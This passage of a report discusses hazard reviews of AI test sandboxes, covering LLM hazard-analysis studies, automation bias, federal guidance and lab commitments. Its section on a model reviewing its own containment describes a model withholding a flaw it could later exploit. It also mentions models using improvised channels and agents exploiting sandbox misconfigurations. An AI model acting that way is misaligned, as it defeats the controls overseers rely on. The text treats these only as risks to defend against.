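AI could make frequent reviews cheaper still. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini) the same piping diagram and a standard prompt, then compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. The cheapest worksheet cost about one US cent. All four models scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the experts' version, but at most 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. A worksheet can therefore look like an expert's and still be mostly wrong, so a quick check by a busy engineer is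 a poor safeguard.

Those models are old now, and the study used only one diagram. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on cases from a set of 3,000 hazard analyses by car-industry engineers. All the cases concerned a car that accelerates or applies torque when it should not. The models were very good at identifying who was at risk but poor at explaining how the danger arose in the particular driving situation. They also had trouble rating the risk, and the best score was 0.261, where 1 would be perfect.

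Asking the models to write out their reasoning often made their ratings worse. Among cases that needed special safety measures, the share they rated as not needing any rose from 14.9 to 41 per cent. Wu and colleagues conclude that models are better suited to exploring hazards than to assessing risk on their own.

An AI's draft may also change how people think. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that engineers who start from an AI's analysis tend to stay within its categories, spend most of their time checking its findings, and doubt any hazard missing from it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may then shorten the schedule. Siddique calls the result a "competence shadow" and calculates its effect for several ways of dividing the work.

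| Who does what | Share of hazards found in Siddique's example |
|---|---|
| One person works alone | 85% |
| The model writes a draft, and one person reviews it | 68% |
| Three people and the model work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| People do the analysis, and the model handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| One person finishes an analysis, then asks the model what is missing | 90% |

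The second row assumes that the model finds 65 per cent of the hazards alone. The reviewer would normally find 85 per cent of any set of hazards but, under the influence of the draft and a shorter schedule, finds only 8.6 per cent of those the model missed:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68

Siddique chose these inputs as illustrations and did not measure them. The comparison is also uneven, because three people work separately in one arrangement but only one reviews the draft in another. With three reviewers, the same formula gives about 73 per cent, which is still the lowest figure in the table. As evidence that AI help can worsen performance, Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which it lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

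A laboratory can avoid most of the problem with little extra work if the team completes its worksheet before asking a model for missing deviations. People can also wrongly dismiss a model's suggestions, as Anthropic's reviewers did with correct flags, so the team should record why it rejects a suggestion.

### When the model reviews its own containment

The model best at finding flaws in a sandbox may be the one the sandbox has to contain. A weaker model would be less dangerous to use but would probably miss more flaws. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* tested a roughly analogous case by having an AI-assisted hazard-analysis tool analyse its own design, then counting how many of the researchers' safety principles the analysis recovered. A strong pair of models recovered 18 of the 21 principles for how the tool should write an analysis and all eight for how people should govern it. A weaker pair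 recovered 12 and three. Neither pair had anything to gain by leaving a principle out, so the experiment does not show whether a model would report a flaw it could later exploit.

If the model reports a flaw in the sandbox, an engineer can confirm it by reproducing it, so the laboratory does not have to trust the model. If the model reports no flaws, the sandbox may be sound, but the model may also have missed a flaw or withheld one. The laboratory therefore should not count a report of no flaws as a safeguard or accept it in place of the test from inside the sandbox.

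A model that reviews the containment also receives a detailed description of it. The laboratory should delete the model's notes before the evaluation and keep the transcripts out of its training data, since some of OpenAI's models had learned in training to use improvised channels. Lu would apply the same restrictions to agents that help with an evaluation as to the agent under test, so that none of them could change the controls or the evidence.

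### Laws and promises in December 2026

The American process safety rule covers hazardous chemicals, so it does not require a laboratory to review an AI test. The most relevant government document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the federal standards, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes the document as the most detailed federal guidance on securing test sandboxes, though it is voluntary.

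Many of its recommendations would fit on a HAZOP action list: give each run single-use infrastructure, state the scope, allow connections only to approved addresses, and test the controls before relying on them. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They also recommend running drills and, after an incident, checking and strengthening the containment before resuming. Their definition of a near miss includes events that posed a foreseeable risk of an incident without causing one, so an open connection that no agent used could count.

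Six companies have also made promises to the White House. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to these dates:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
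| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These commitments are also voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the five specifically mentions test environments. European or state laws may impose further duties, depending on how regulators apply the laws' general AI risk requirements to tests.

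The January standards would still be a convenient place to require a hazard review, a start-up check and a new review after each defined change. An auditor could then pick ten recent changes to a test environment and ask for the review of each one, the resulting actions, and the name of the person who could have stopped the test.
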